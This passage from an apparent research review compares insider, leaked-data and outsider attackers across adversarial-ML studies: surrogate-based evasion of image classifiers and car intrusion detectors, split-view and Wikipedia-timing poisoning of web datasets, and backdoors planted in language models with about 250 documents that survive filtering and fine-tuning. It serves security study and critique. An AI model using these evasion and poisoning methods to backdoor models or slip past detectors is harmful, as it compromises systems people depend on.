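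One possible cause is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class as CIFAR-10, so each picture may have more influence on what the model learns, and sharing the exact pictures would matter more. Another is that the researchers trained for 10 passes through the data on Fashion-MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100, and longer training gives a network more chance to fit quirks of individual pictures. They also used different sizes of network for different collections, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

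The correlations also show only how consistently attack success rises with data overlap, not how much it rises, so 0.82 could describe a small gain. The overlap percentage covers only images in classes that both models share. If two models with 50 classes each share only 2, "100% shared data" covers only about 4% of each model's training data.

Richards and colleagues then changed the attack so that it couldn't depend on any one class. At each step it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, and it averages the resulting changes over many selections. The new attack's success rose with the share of common data and hardly depended on the number of common classes, which suggests mismatched classes had caused at least some of the confusion. They present results for it only on CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and a single run on part of the larger ImageNet collection, so the negative correlation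 on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds attack images to the training data, on both the surrogate and the victim. On Mini-ImageNet, the adversarially trained victim was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than an ordinary one. This gap was larger when the models shared fewer classes, but it was almost unrelated to how much data they shared. One reason for the gap may be that the surrogate was adversarially trained too. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) examined this possibility with 36 image models in *Defense That Attacks*, and argued that robustness tests should also measure how well attacks built on a model transfer to others.

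### Data source, architecture and class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test the commercial models of large technology companies, but realised that they had no idea what data to train a surrogate on. The DUMB framework in their paper, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describes an attacker by whether the surrogate matches the victim in dataset source, model architecture and balance (the proportion of training examples in each class). This gives eight cases, from a match on all three to a match on none.

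The researchers collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they trained 24 models, one for every combination of two sources, three architectures and four levels of balance. They tested seven attacks that use a surrogate model or the victim model's scores, along with six simple edits such as blurring, in a total of 12,960 tests.

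Architecture had the clearest effect. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, even if their data came from different search engines, and nearly failed when the architectures differed. On the men-and-women task, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases, presumably the four with matching architectures. In two of those four, the surrogate and victim used different data sources, so the attacker can't have needed the exact training set there.

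Attackers also had plenty of room to alter the images. Alecci and colleagues accepted altered images with an average similarity to the originals as low as 0.4, where 1 means identical. An attacker with this much freedom can succeed with a less accurate surrogate, so having the right data might have helped more under a stricter limit.

Their separate analysis of data source is hard to interpret. They compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with the reverse, and concluded that the choice of data affects transfer. But the attacker lacks the victim's data in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how much having that data would help. They also report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, even though they describe the two distributions as almost overlapping, but no significant difference for men and women, where the difference looked larger.

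Even comparing matched with mismatched sources would need care, because with only one model per combination, a surrogate that matches the victim on all three counts is the victim itself. Switching from that surrogate to one trained on a different source deprives the attacker of the victim's parameters as well as its data. A fairer comparison would use only surrogates that differ from the victim in balance, some trained on the victim's source and some on the other.

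When the victim model was trained on four times as many images of one class as of the other, attackers could easily make it misclassify the rarer class, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Causing the opposite error was very hard. This difference could favour attackers in security, where malicious examples are often the rarer class, but Alecci and colleagues tested only photographs.

Some attackers may not need a surrogate model. For each task, Alecci and colleagues made 336 comparisons between a simple edit and an attack based on a surrogate, and the simple edit worked better in 79 to 101 of them. In most of these cases, the surrogate's architecture didn't match the target's. The most effective edit, a black square over the middle of the picture, is also the easiest for a person to notice.

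A follow-up, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), applies the framework to deepfake detectors and tests how well adversarial training protects them. It keeps the class balance equal and varies only the dataset and architecture. It calls an attacker "white-box" if both match, although in Biggio and Roli's terms the attacker would also need to know the parameters.

### Whether exact training data matter for evasion

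The results disagree partly because the models differ in how much they depend on particular examples. Demontis and colleagues used many simple models, which depend less on individual examples, and their digit surrogates worked well without any of the victim's images. They identify the surrogate's complexity and the target's inherent vulnerability as the two main factors in transfer. The target's vulnerability could also help explain the DUMB results, where attacks transferred poorly to the nearly perfect bicycle classifiers and well to the less accurate ones for men and women.

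An attacker can also use the victim model's answers in place of its training data. In an earlier black-box study by Papernot and colleagues, attacks on a digit classifier succeeded over 80% of the time without the victim's training set. The attacker generated new images from a small starting set and had the victim label them. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference from their own 19% success rate to this data augmentation, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the victim. Richards and colleagues similarly note that each answer from the victim gives the attacker some information about its training data. An operator who keeps the training set secret but answers unlimited queries therefore loses part of the benefit of secrecy.

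Shared pretraining may have a similar effect. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned standard image networks, which normally means taking parameters already trained on a large general collection and adjusting them for the new task. If the surrogate and victim started from the same published parameters, they already had much in common before either was trained on images from Bing or Google. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing the architecture could then come from knowing the starting parameters. Richards and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their attackers had to rely more on the data.

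The exact training set also helps an attacker more when the available substitute is worse. Demontis and colleagues, and Richards and colleagues at 0% overlap, drew the attacker's data from the same collection as the victim's, which is about as good a substitute as an outsider could find. The attackers of PDFrate had to gather their data from other sources. For those who already knew the features and classifier type, having the real training set instead made a large difference at the stricter cut-off. Experiments that split one collection in two therefore probably underestimate how much a leaked training set would help an attacker who would otherwise have to build one from scratch.

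## An intrusion detector in a car: insider, leaked data and outsider compared

The digit, photograph and PDF experiments gave conflicting results on how much the exact training data help an attacker. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Carminati and Zanero, 2025) studies this question with three more realistic attackers. All three try to get malicious messages past an intrusion detector in a car.

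- The white-box attacker knows everything about the detector. Longari and colleagues associate this with an insider, or with someone who has deeply compromised the system.
- The grey-box attacker has the detector's training data, for example from a leak, but not the detector itself.
- The black-box attacker has neither and relies on data from a similar vehicle.

The three attackers send the same kinds of malicious message over the same network, and the insider has no extra authority over the car, so the comparison is mostly about what each attacker knows.

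### The car's network and the six detectors

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run everything from cruise control to the entertainment system. They exchange short messages over a shared connection called the controller area network (CAN) bus. Each message carries an identifier, which indicates the sending unit, and up to 64 bits of data, such as the speed or the position of a wheel. CAN has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker who takes over one unit can send messages that appear to come from another. *Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, cites the remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 as the case that made the problem prominent.

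The researchers tested six anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when a message differs from it. All six check the content of messages, not their timing.

- FFNN is the simplest. It compresses one message at a time and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the message is abnormal.
- CANdito is the most complex. It does the same with 40 messages at once.
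- The other four are predictors. They read 39 messages, predict the next one, and treat a large error as a sign of an attack. Two use a neural-network component called an LSTM, which carries information from earlier messages to later ones, and two use a lighter alternative called a GRU. Each type comes in a short and a long version.

Most of the results come from ReCAN, a set of recordings from a Giulia Veloce on city roads and highways. The recordings contain no attacks, so the researchers added five kinds with software. The table gives the share of malicious messages that three of the detectors caught before anyone tried to disguise them.

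| Attack | What the attacker sends | FFNN | CANdito | Long LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | random values | 92% | 98% | 84% |
| Continuous change | old genuine messages, with one signal moved gradually to an arbitrary value | 43% | 78% | 63% |
| Change to minimum | the same, with the signal moved to zero | 52% | 78% | 56% |
| Masquerade replay | old genuine messages in place of the current ones | 0% | 36% | 26% |
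| Injection replay | old genuine messages in between the current ones | 0% | 42% | 54% |

FFNN misses replayed messages because each one is perfectly normal by itself, and only its place in the sequence is wrong.

Car makers are secretive about what the messages mean, so the researchers had to infer which bits belong to which signal from how often each bit changes. The detectors work on these inferred signals, and the surrogates seem to have used them too. If so, even the outsider had the right features, and the experiment can't show how hiding them would have affected the attack.

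### How the attackers disguise a message

The attackers start from a message they want to send and adjust it until a detector no longer raises an alarm. Let $x$ be the signals in the message and $F(x)$ the detector's anomaly score minus its alarm threshold, so that the detector raises an alarm when $F(x)$ is positive. One of the three methods, DeepFool, repeatedly applies the step

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - (1+\epsilon)\,\frac{F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|^2}\,\nabla F(x).$$

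If the score were linear, a single step would move the message just past the threshold, with the small number $\epsilon$ making the step slightly longer. A neural network isn't linear, so DeepFool may need many steps. The second method, L2 BIM, moves in the same direction in steps of fixed length. The third, Decay BIM, uses steps that shrink over time, and it usually lowered detection the least.

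The white-box attacker computes $F$ from the real detector and its threshold, while the other two attackers compute it from a surrogate. Their search stops as soon as the surrogate raises no alarm, so the message may end up just under the surrogate's threshold but still over the real detector's.

### The headline figures

Overall, the attacker with leaked data did better than the outsider and worse than the insider, as Longari and colleagues had expected. On ReCAN, the largest drop in detection across many tests was 60 percentage points for the insider, who had full knowledge, 39 for the attacker with leaked data and 43 for the outsider, who had neither. The outsider's figure is higher than that of the attacker with leaked data, but the three maxima come from different detectors and attacks, so they don't compare the attackers directly.

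The test setup also gave the outsider an advantage. The outsider's 43-point drop came from an FFNN surrogate attacking an FFNN target. The attacker with leaked data never used a surrogate of the same design as its target, because Longari and colleagues used the same six trained models as both surrogates and targets. An FFNN trained on the leaked data was the target itself, so they counted that test as full knowledge. The leaked-data attacker's 39-point drop came from a short GRU surrogate attacking a long GRU.

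There are other reasons to be cautious about the 43. It comes from the change-to-minimum attack, where FFNN caught only 8% of the disguised messages whether the attacker had full knowledge or just a surrogate trained on separate data. The result was similar for the long LSTM, where the outsider with a matching design reduced detection to 13% and the insider to 15%. In the fuzzy attack, the same outsider reduced it to 59% and the insider to 24%. It isn't obvious why knowing the detector's parameters should help so much in the fuzzy attack but not in the change-to-minimum attack.

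### The model and its training data

The comparison is clearer for the fuzzy attack on the long LSTM, which normally detected 84% of the attack messages. An attacker who ran DeepFool on the detector itself cut this to 24%. With a short LSTM as a surrogate, detection fell to 53% if the surrogate was trained on the leaked data and 62% if it was trained on separate data. Access to the leaked data therefore lowered detection by about 9 points, and access to the detector as well lowered it by another 29.

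The benefit of the leaked data depended on the surrogate, and with a GRU it almost disappeared.

| Model used to design the attack | Long LSTM's detection rate, leaked data | Long LSTM's detection rate, separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Long LSTM | 24% (the target itself) | 59% |
| Short LSTM | 53% | 62% |
| Long GRU | 62% | 62% |
| Short GRU | 64% | 65% |
| FFNN | 82% | 84% |
| CANdito | 84% | 84% |

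The choice of surrogate mattered more than the source of its data. The surrogate had to be a predictor, since FFNN and CANdito surrogates were nearly useless against the long LSTM even with the leaked data. Among predictors, one with exactly the target's design did little better than the others.

The other predictors show the same pattern. The next table averages the published drops in detection across all four predictors, including only cases where the surrogate was a predictor.

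| Attack and method | Full knowledge | Leaked data, different design | Separate data, same design | Separate data, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy, DeepFool | 58 points | 24 | 21 | 20 |
| Fuzzy, L2 BIM | 23 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Continuous change, DeepFool | 39 | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| Continuous change, L2 BIM | 47 | 25 | 12 | 11 |

Knowing the exact design added about one point. The leaked data added between 1 and 14 points, and having the real trained detector added another 20 to 35. Having the detector therefore helped far more than having its training data in most of these tests, though the data also made a substantial difference in the last row.

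Part of that difference may be due to larger changes to the signals, because the researchers didn't hold the size of the changes constant. They took the largest change to any one signal in each message, as a share of that signal's range, and averaged it over the messages. For continuous change with L2 BIM, the average was 13% for the short LSTM surrogate trained on leaked data and 9% for the one trained on separate data. With DeepFool it was 25% for both, and the advantage of the leaked data over the separate data was much smaller.

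### What the comparison can't separate

Longari and colleagues describe the outsider as using data from a similar vehicle, but they gave this attacker a different part of the same dataset. This probably understates the value of a leak, as in the image experiments that split one collection in two. Recordings from a different car, even of the same model, could differ in equipment, driver and roads.

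The attacker with full knowledge has several advantages at once: the design, the training data, the parameters and the alarm threshold. Nobody has tested the car's detector against an attacker who knows the design and uses the leaked data to train a new copy. Nasr and colleagues' results for such an attacker against Gmail's file-type detector suggest that the parameters account for much of the gap here too.

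The threshold might also matter a good deal. An attacker who doesn't know it could leave more room for error by continuing to adjust the message until its score was well below the surrogate's own threshold. The researchers' search stopped at the first success, so their results probably understate what a careful attacker could do with a surrogate.

None of the three attackers in the main comparison learned anything from the target detector's responses. *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations* (2025) calls attacks that rely on transfer from a surrogate "non-pure" black-box attacks, unlike those that work directly on the target, and describes research on black-box attacks against CAN detectors as relatively underdeveloped. An outsider who bought the same model of car might be able to test messages on its detector, and could then be considerably more dangerous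 than the outsider in this experiment.

### Differences between detectors and datasets

CANdito was the hardest detector to evade in most tests. In the fuzzy attack, an attacker with full knowledge reduced its detection rate only from 98% to 89%, while the predictors' rates fell by more than 50 points. An attacker with the leaked data and a long GRU surrogate did slightly better against CANdito, reducing detection to 86%. With separate data, the same surrogate reduced detection only to 95%, so against this detector the training data helped the attacker more than direct access to the model did.

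Cerracchio and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that an attack through a surrogate model could work better than one with full knowledge of the target. Attacks using an LSTM surrogate trained on CANdito's own data worked better than direct attacks on CANdito in four of their five tests. In the injection-replay test, CANdito normally caught 73% of the messages. It caught 66% when the attacker worked directly on it and 56% when the attacker used the LSTM. The researchers attribute the surrogate's advantage to the way CANdito reconstructs 40 messages at once. Each change to the input also changes the output it has to match, so the search has trouble converging.

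The size of the changes in the 2025 fuzzy test supports this explanation. When DeepFool worked on CANdito directly, the largest change to a signal averaged only 1% of the signal's range, compared with 76% when it worked on the long GRU. The search seems to have got stuck before it changed much. CANdito may therefore appear resistant partly because DeepFool doesn't suit it, and another method might work better. Full knowledge still isn't a handicap, because an insider who has CANdito and its training data can also train the simpler surrogate.

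The results were quite different on the second dataset, CarHacking, which contains attacks injected into a real car to falsify the engine speed or the gear. Every detector caught all of these messages when the attacker left them undisguised. Longari and colleagues suggest that they may be easier to detect because safety limited what the dataset's creators could do. Only DeepFool evaded detection, but where it worked the drops were large, reaching 85 points for FFNN when the attacker had full knowledge. The "up to 60" figure therefore applies only to ReCAN. CANdito again held up better than most detectors, as did the long GRU against the engine-speed attack.

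### When partial knowledge backfired

Longari and colleagues found that some attempts to disguise a message made it easier to detect. The effect was clearest when an attacker with leaked data used FFNN or CANdito as a surrogate for one of the predictors. In the change-to-minimum attack, detection by the predictors rose by as much as 17 points.

That figure is doubtful because it comes from a test in which the attacker, guided by the CANdito surrogate, barely changed the messages. Equally small changes in the continuous-change attack did not affect detection. The predictors caught 54–58% of barely altered change-to-minimum messages in the tests with separate data, compared with 67–68% in the tests with leaked data. The researchers may have measured the normal detection rate on a somewhat different set of messages. If so, much of the apparent increase did not come from the disguise.

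There is better evidence for a smaller effect, in which disguising an attack makes it slightly easier to detect. In the masquerade-replay attack, disguises designed on CANdito raised detection by the predictors by about one point. FFNN also caught slightly more replayed messages after the attacker altered them, though it still missed nearly all of them. A replayed message is identical to genuine traffic, so FFNN has nothing unusual to detect, and any alteration can only make the message look stranger. Cerracchio and colleagues also reported that disguises designed on CANdito sometimes increased detection by other models.

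Even a small effect of this kind matters to an attacker who gets no feedback and so can't tell whether a disguise works or backfires.

### Whether the altered messages kept their effect

A disguised message is only useful if it still does what the attacker wanted. The researchers checked this by plotting the signals the attacker intended to send, the disguised versions, and the signals the car would normally have sent.

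In the continuous-change and change-to-minimum attacks, disguising the false signal often undid the attack, because the search moved the signal back towards its normal value as the easiest way to make it look normal. In one example from the 2024 study, the disguised signal was so close to ordinary traffic that Cerracchio and colleagues judged the result almost the same as no attack. This was most common when the changes exceeded about 15% of a signal's range. A falling detection rate can therefore exaggerate how much an attacker has gained.

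The 60-point drop has a similar problem, because it required changes averaging 76% of the range in the most altered signal. This may not matter for a fuzzy attack, which sends random values mainly to find out how a system behaves, but an attacker who wanted a specific false speed reading would probably have lost it. The masquerade-replay result for CANdito is smaller but arguably more worrying, because full knowledge reduced detection from 36% to 12% with changes of only about 1%, which are much less likely to have altered what the message does.

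The detection rates also refer to single messages, while an attack usually needs many. In the 2024 study, each attack was a run of 25 messages. If the runs were equally long in 2025, a detection rate of 24% would give about six alarms per run, compared with about 21 before the disguise. At the false alarm rate in the 2024 study, 25 harmless messages would produce only about one false alarm. A system that counted alarms over a short period might therefore still detect the attack.

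The attacker must also get the timing right. The main tests in 2024 assumed that the attacker could predict the car's traffic and prepare the disguise in time. Cerracchio and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could instead prepare a sequence in advance and wait for a suitable moment to send it. For 10 of the 12 message identifiers they studied, this was reliable only if the preceding traffic almost exactly matched the traffic the attacker had prepared for. The other two carried signals that changed slowly and stayed around a few common values, which gave the attacker many more opportunities. Knowing how a particular signal behaves can therefore be as necessary as knowing the detector.

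The researchers had no car to test on and worked only with recorded traffic. In a moving car, a false message can change how the vehicle behaves, which changes the messages that follow and may reveal the attack. The researchers also didn't know what most of the signals meant, so they could compare the signals' shapes but not say what the car would have done. An employee of the manufacturer or a supplier might know what the signals mean, and could use that to choose changes that get past the detector without cancelling the attack. None of the three attackers had this knowledge, so the experiment may underestimate what a real insider could do.

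## Training sets gathered from the web: knowing what will be collected and when

The attackers in the car study faced a finished detector, but a poisoner has to act before training, and often before the operator has collected the data. It helps the poisoner to know which sources the operator will collect, when, and what its filters will discard. A poisoner who wants to cause one particular error also benefits from knowing which training examples are close to the target, because those most influence the model's output on it.

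For models trained on web data, an outsider can often look up some of these facts. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether such public information was enough to get chosen material into a large training set. Most earlier research had assumed that the attacker could do this. The attacker in the 2023 paper had no insider information, only the list of web addresses that the dataset's maintainers had published.

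### Content that changes after it is listed

Large image collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, are lists of web addresses of images, each paired with a caption. Their maintainers don't distribute the images themselves, for reasons of storage, privacy or copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. If someone has replaced an image in the meantime, they get the new image with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

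An attacker can gain control of images listed in a training set by buying the expired web domains that hosted them. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a larger collection. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to compile it, and some domains had already expired.

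The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the collection, because the domain's owner controls what every later visitor receives. To find out how many people this would affect, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the collections for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

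The attacker couldn't change the captions but could read them, and so could choose domains whose images had suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of 20 targets they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained one model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture for six of ten targets, and made a safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe for nine of the other ten.

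Six of the collections now include a hash of each image, a value that changes if the file changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. The check stops the attack for anyone who uses it, but it also discards images whose changes were harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.1 million matched the originals. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, and three collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

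### Snapshots taken at predictable times

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors usually undo vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

At the time of their study, the English Wikipedia made two snapshots a month. The software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and the site published its progress. Using earlier snapshots, the researchers could predict to within about 30 minutes when the software would reach most articles. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives other editors time to undo the change. The researchers estimated that an attacker who best balanced these two risks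 could have poisoned 6.5% of articles. They based this estimate on past edits, without making any of their own, and ignored Wikipedia's limits on mass editing. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

They didn't calculate how often an attacker would succeed without knowing the timing, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. With snapshots about 15 days apart, an edit made at a random moment would have had about a 0.7% chance of still being there when the snapshot reached the article. Knowing the timing would then have made success roughly ten times as likely. The real advantage may have been smaller, because some bad edits last for days.

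Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested two remedies. One was to process the articles in random order over a longer period. Only insiders would then know when each article would be collected, so this would do less against an attacker who could see the schedule. The other was to hold each snapshot back for a day or so and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it, which would work even if the attacker knew exactly when the snapshot was taken.

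### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so this suggested that poisoning them would take more documents and that an attacker would need to know roughly how large the dataset was. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

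The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran each combination of model size and document count three times. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

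The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

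The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

A leak of the dataset's total size would therefore be of little use to a poisoner, while anything that helps get a few hundred documents into it could be very useful. However, Anthropic's summary of the study describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The researchers also put the 250 documents directly into the training set, so the figure counts only documents that got in.

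### Getting documents through the filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an outsider's text would reach a training set. The attacker uses automated tools to post comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages the developer will collect. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the data for language models. They ran these pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set.

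| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Each percentage applies to what passed the previous stage, so multiplying them gives the overall rate. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set.

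By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections, which anyone can see, would need about 6,300 of them. An attacker who also knew which of those pages would pass the filters would need only about 350, so knowing the filters' decisions in advance could reduce the work by a factor of about 18.

That knowledge seems more useful for choosing pages than for wording comments. The filters judge a whole page, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page it appears on. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the public filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. They didn't test an attacker who used the filters to pick pages, and they say it is still unclear how much an attacker could gain from knowing a pipeline's details. Anyone can run Dolma 3's filters, but outsiders have to guess what a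 developer's private filters do.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. It includes every page with a comment section, although fewer than a quarter of them had a form that accepted comments without an account, and it doesn't factor in spam protection. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler doesn't return. Most importantly, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments might be far too few.

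An attacker who doesn't know how the crawler reads a page could waste the whole effort, for example by buying advertisements to place text on many websites. Common Crawl saves the page without running the scripts that load the advertisements, and Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots.

### What rewriting and later training remove

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, strings of random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of cases, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore probably remove most random-character poison, the kind Souly and colleagues used, but much less poison that reads like an ordinary opinion. An insider would know whether the developer rewrites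 its data, and so which kinds of poison are likely to survive.

Even when poisoned data reaches the model, its effect may not last. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the share of test questions on which the largest model preferred the favoured company was 19.0 percentage points higher. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the difference fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, so fine-tuning removed a larger share of the effect in the largest model.

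Their results before fine-tuning also fit the idea that the absolute amount of poison matters most. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 280,000 at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish.

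Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate depended on how they had distributed the poison, in ways they couldn't explain. They didn't test whether backdoors survive all the training that follows pretraining on web text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that they can. In that study, a model was pretrained on poisoned web text, then taught to operate a computer through typed commands using only clean data.

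This may be consistent with the results on company preferences. A backdoor responds to a trigger that clean data may never contain, so later training has less opportunity to change that response than to change a general preference. If this explanation is right, clean fine-tuning is a weaker defence against backdoors than the company experiment suggests.

### Examples near the boundary

In image classification, the position of the poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, propose a backdoor attack that exploits the thinly populated region between two classes. A neural network turns each image into a list of internal features, $z$. If $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average features of classes $a$ and $b$, the region consists of the points where

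$$\left|\left(z-\frac{\mu_a+\mu_b}{2}\right)\cdot(\mu_a-\mu_b)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is zero halfway between the two averages and grows as the point moves towards either of them. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore gives a thin band around the midpoint. Few training images fall in this band, so there is little clean data to counteract a poisoned example there. The researchers report success rates of at least 90% when poison makes up at most 0.01% of the training data. In their comparison, nine earlier attacks needed between 0.05% and 10%.

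To find the band, the attacker needs a network that produces features similar to the victim's. Feng and colleagues describe three levels of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and has data from the same distribution.
- A grey-box attacker knows the task and the kind of data, but can only approximate the type of model.
- A black-box attacker knows none of these and relies on public models and data.

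Even Feng and colleagues' white-box attacker knows less than Biggio and Roli's, since the model's final parameters don't exist yet when the attacker makes the poison. Feng and colleagues say that their attack works at all three levels of attacker knowledge. If so, hiding the model's design would do little to stop it. This would fit StingRay's results on photographs, which hardly depended on the attacker's knowledge, but not its results on Android malware.

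### Models that keep learning

Some models learn in rounds, taking in new material without retraining from scratch. A cancer-detection system, for example, might learn to recognise new types of cancer as researchers discover them. Kluss and Bunzel (2026) show in *Catastrophic Learning* that an attacker can alter the data in one round so that the model has trouble learning the material in a later one.

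In all six of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks, the attacker needs the data from at least one round and at least one label from another. Four of the attacks also require the model and the training method, though the attacker might approximate the model by querying it. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that the attacker could be a malicious employee, someone who has broken into the database, or an outside firm hired to do the training.

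One simple attack on a model that learns in rounds gives the images in the current round the label of a class that the model will learn later. For example, the attacker might label handwritten 2s as 9s before the model has seen any real 9s. This reduced accuracy on the later class by up to 62 percentage points for digits and up to 40 for small photographs. The attacker needed to know which class was coming and that the model learned in rounds, but nothing else about the model. Staff who plan the training would normally know which classes are coming, while an outsider might have to infer them from the model's purpose.

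Knowing the model didn't always produce a stronger attack. Two of the better-informed methods made slight changes to one round to damage the next, but they had weak and inconsistent effects on the later class and sometimes made it easier to learn. Two others changed the data of the round they were meant to damage, and usually reduced accuracy on it to near zero. The simple label swap was therefore the better method for an attacker who can't reach the later round's data, but Kluss and Bunzel changed every label in a round, which a basic check of the data would probably reveal. The subtler methods altered fewer than half of the images. The tests used only ten classes, one per round.

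### Insiders in data collection and labelling

Someone who works on data collection knows the sources, the dates and the filters, and may also be able to see which documents ended up in the training set. An outsider who posts thousands of comments gets no such feedback, so they can't tell whether to continue, change the text or try different sites. None of these experiments compared an insider with an outsider on the same pipeline, so the size of the insider's advantage is uncertain. The difference between 6,300 pages and 350 roughly indicates its size for one type of attack, but assumes the insider can predict the filters perfectly.

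An insider who labels the data can choose the captions, while the outsider described by Carlini and colleagues had to work with captions that other people had written. A leaked copy of the labels wouldn't give an outsider this control, but it could still help them find examples near the target or learn which labels the operator planned to add next.

Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning may be in the strongest position to poison a model. Their examples don't have to make it through a web crawl and enter training late, which leaves less training on clean data afterward that might weaken the poison. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the public web.

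## Road vehicles: knowledge of the scene, the sensor and the driving software

Unlike a data poisoner, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign attacks a trained model from outside the car, usually without access to the car's computer. The sticker has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and after the camera's lens and electronics have turned the scene into an image. Even if it fools the model, it may not change how the car drives, because other software decides how to respond to the model's output.

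An attacker may know about the model itself, the software around it, the sensor or the scene. Much of this knowledge doesn't require a leak, since anyone can photograph a junction, and anyone with enough money can buy a laser scanner or rent the car. Most experiments on vehicles simulate this kind of outsider, so they can suggest how much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker but rarely compare insiders with outsiders directly.

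### Averaging over viewing conditions

A car's camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, so attackers usually look for a single change that works well on average over the conditions they expect. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this for road signs with a method called RP2. It looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

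$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

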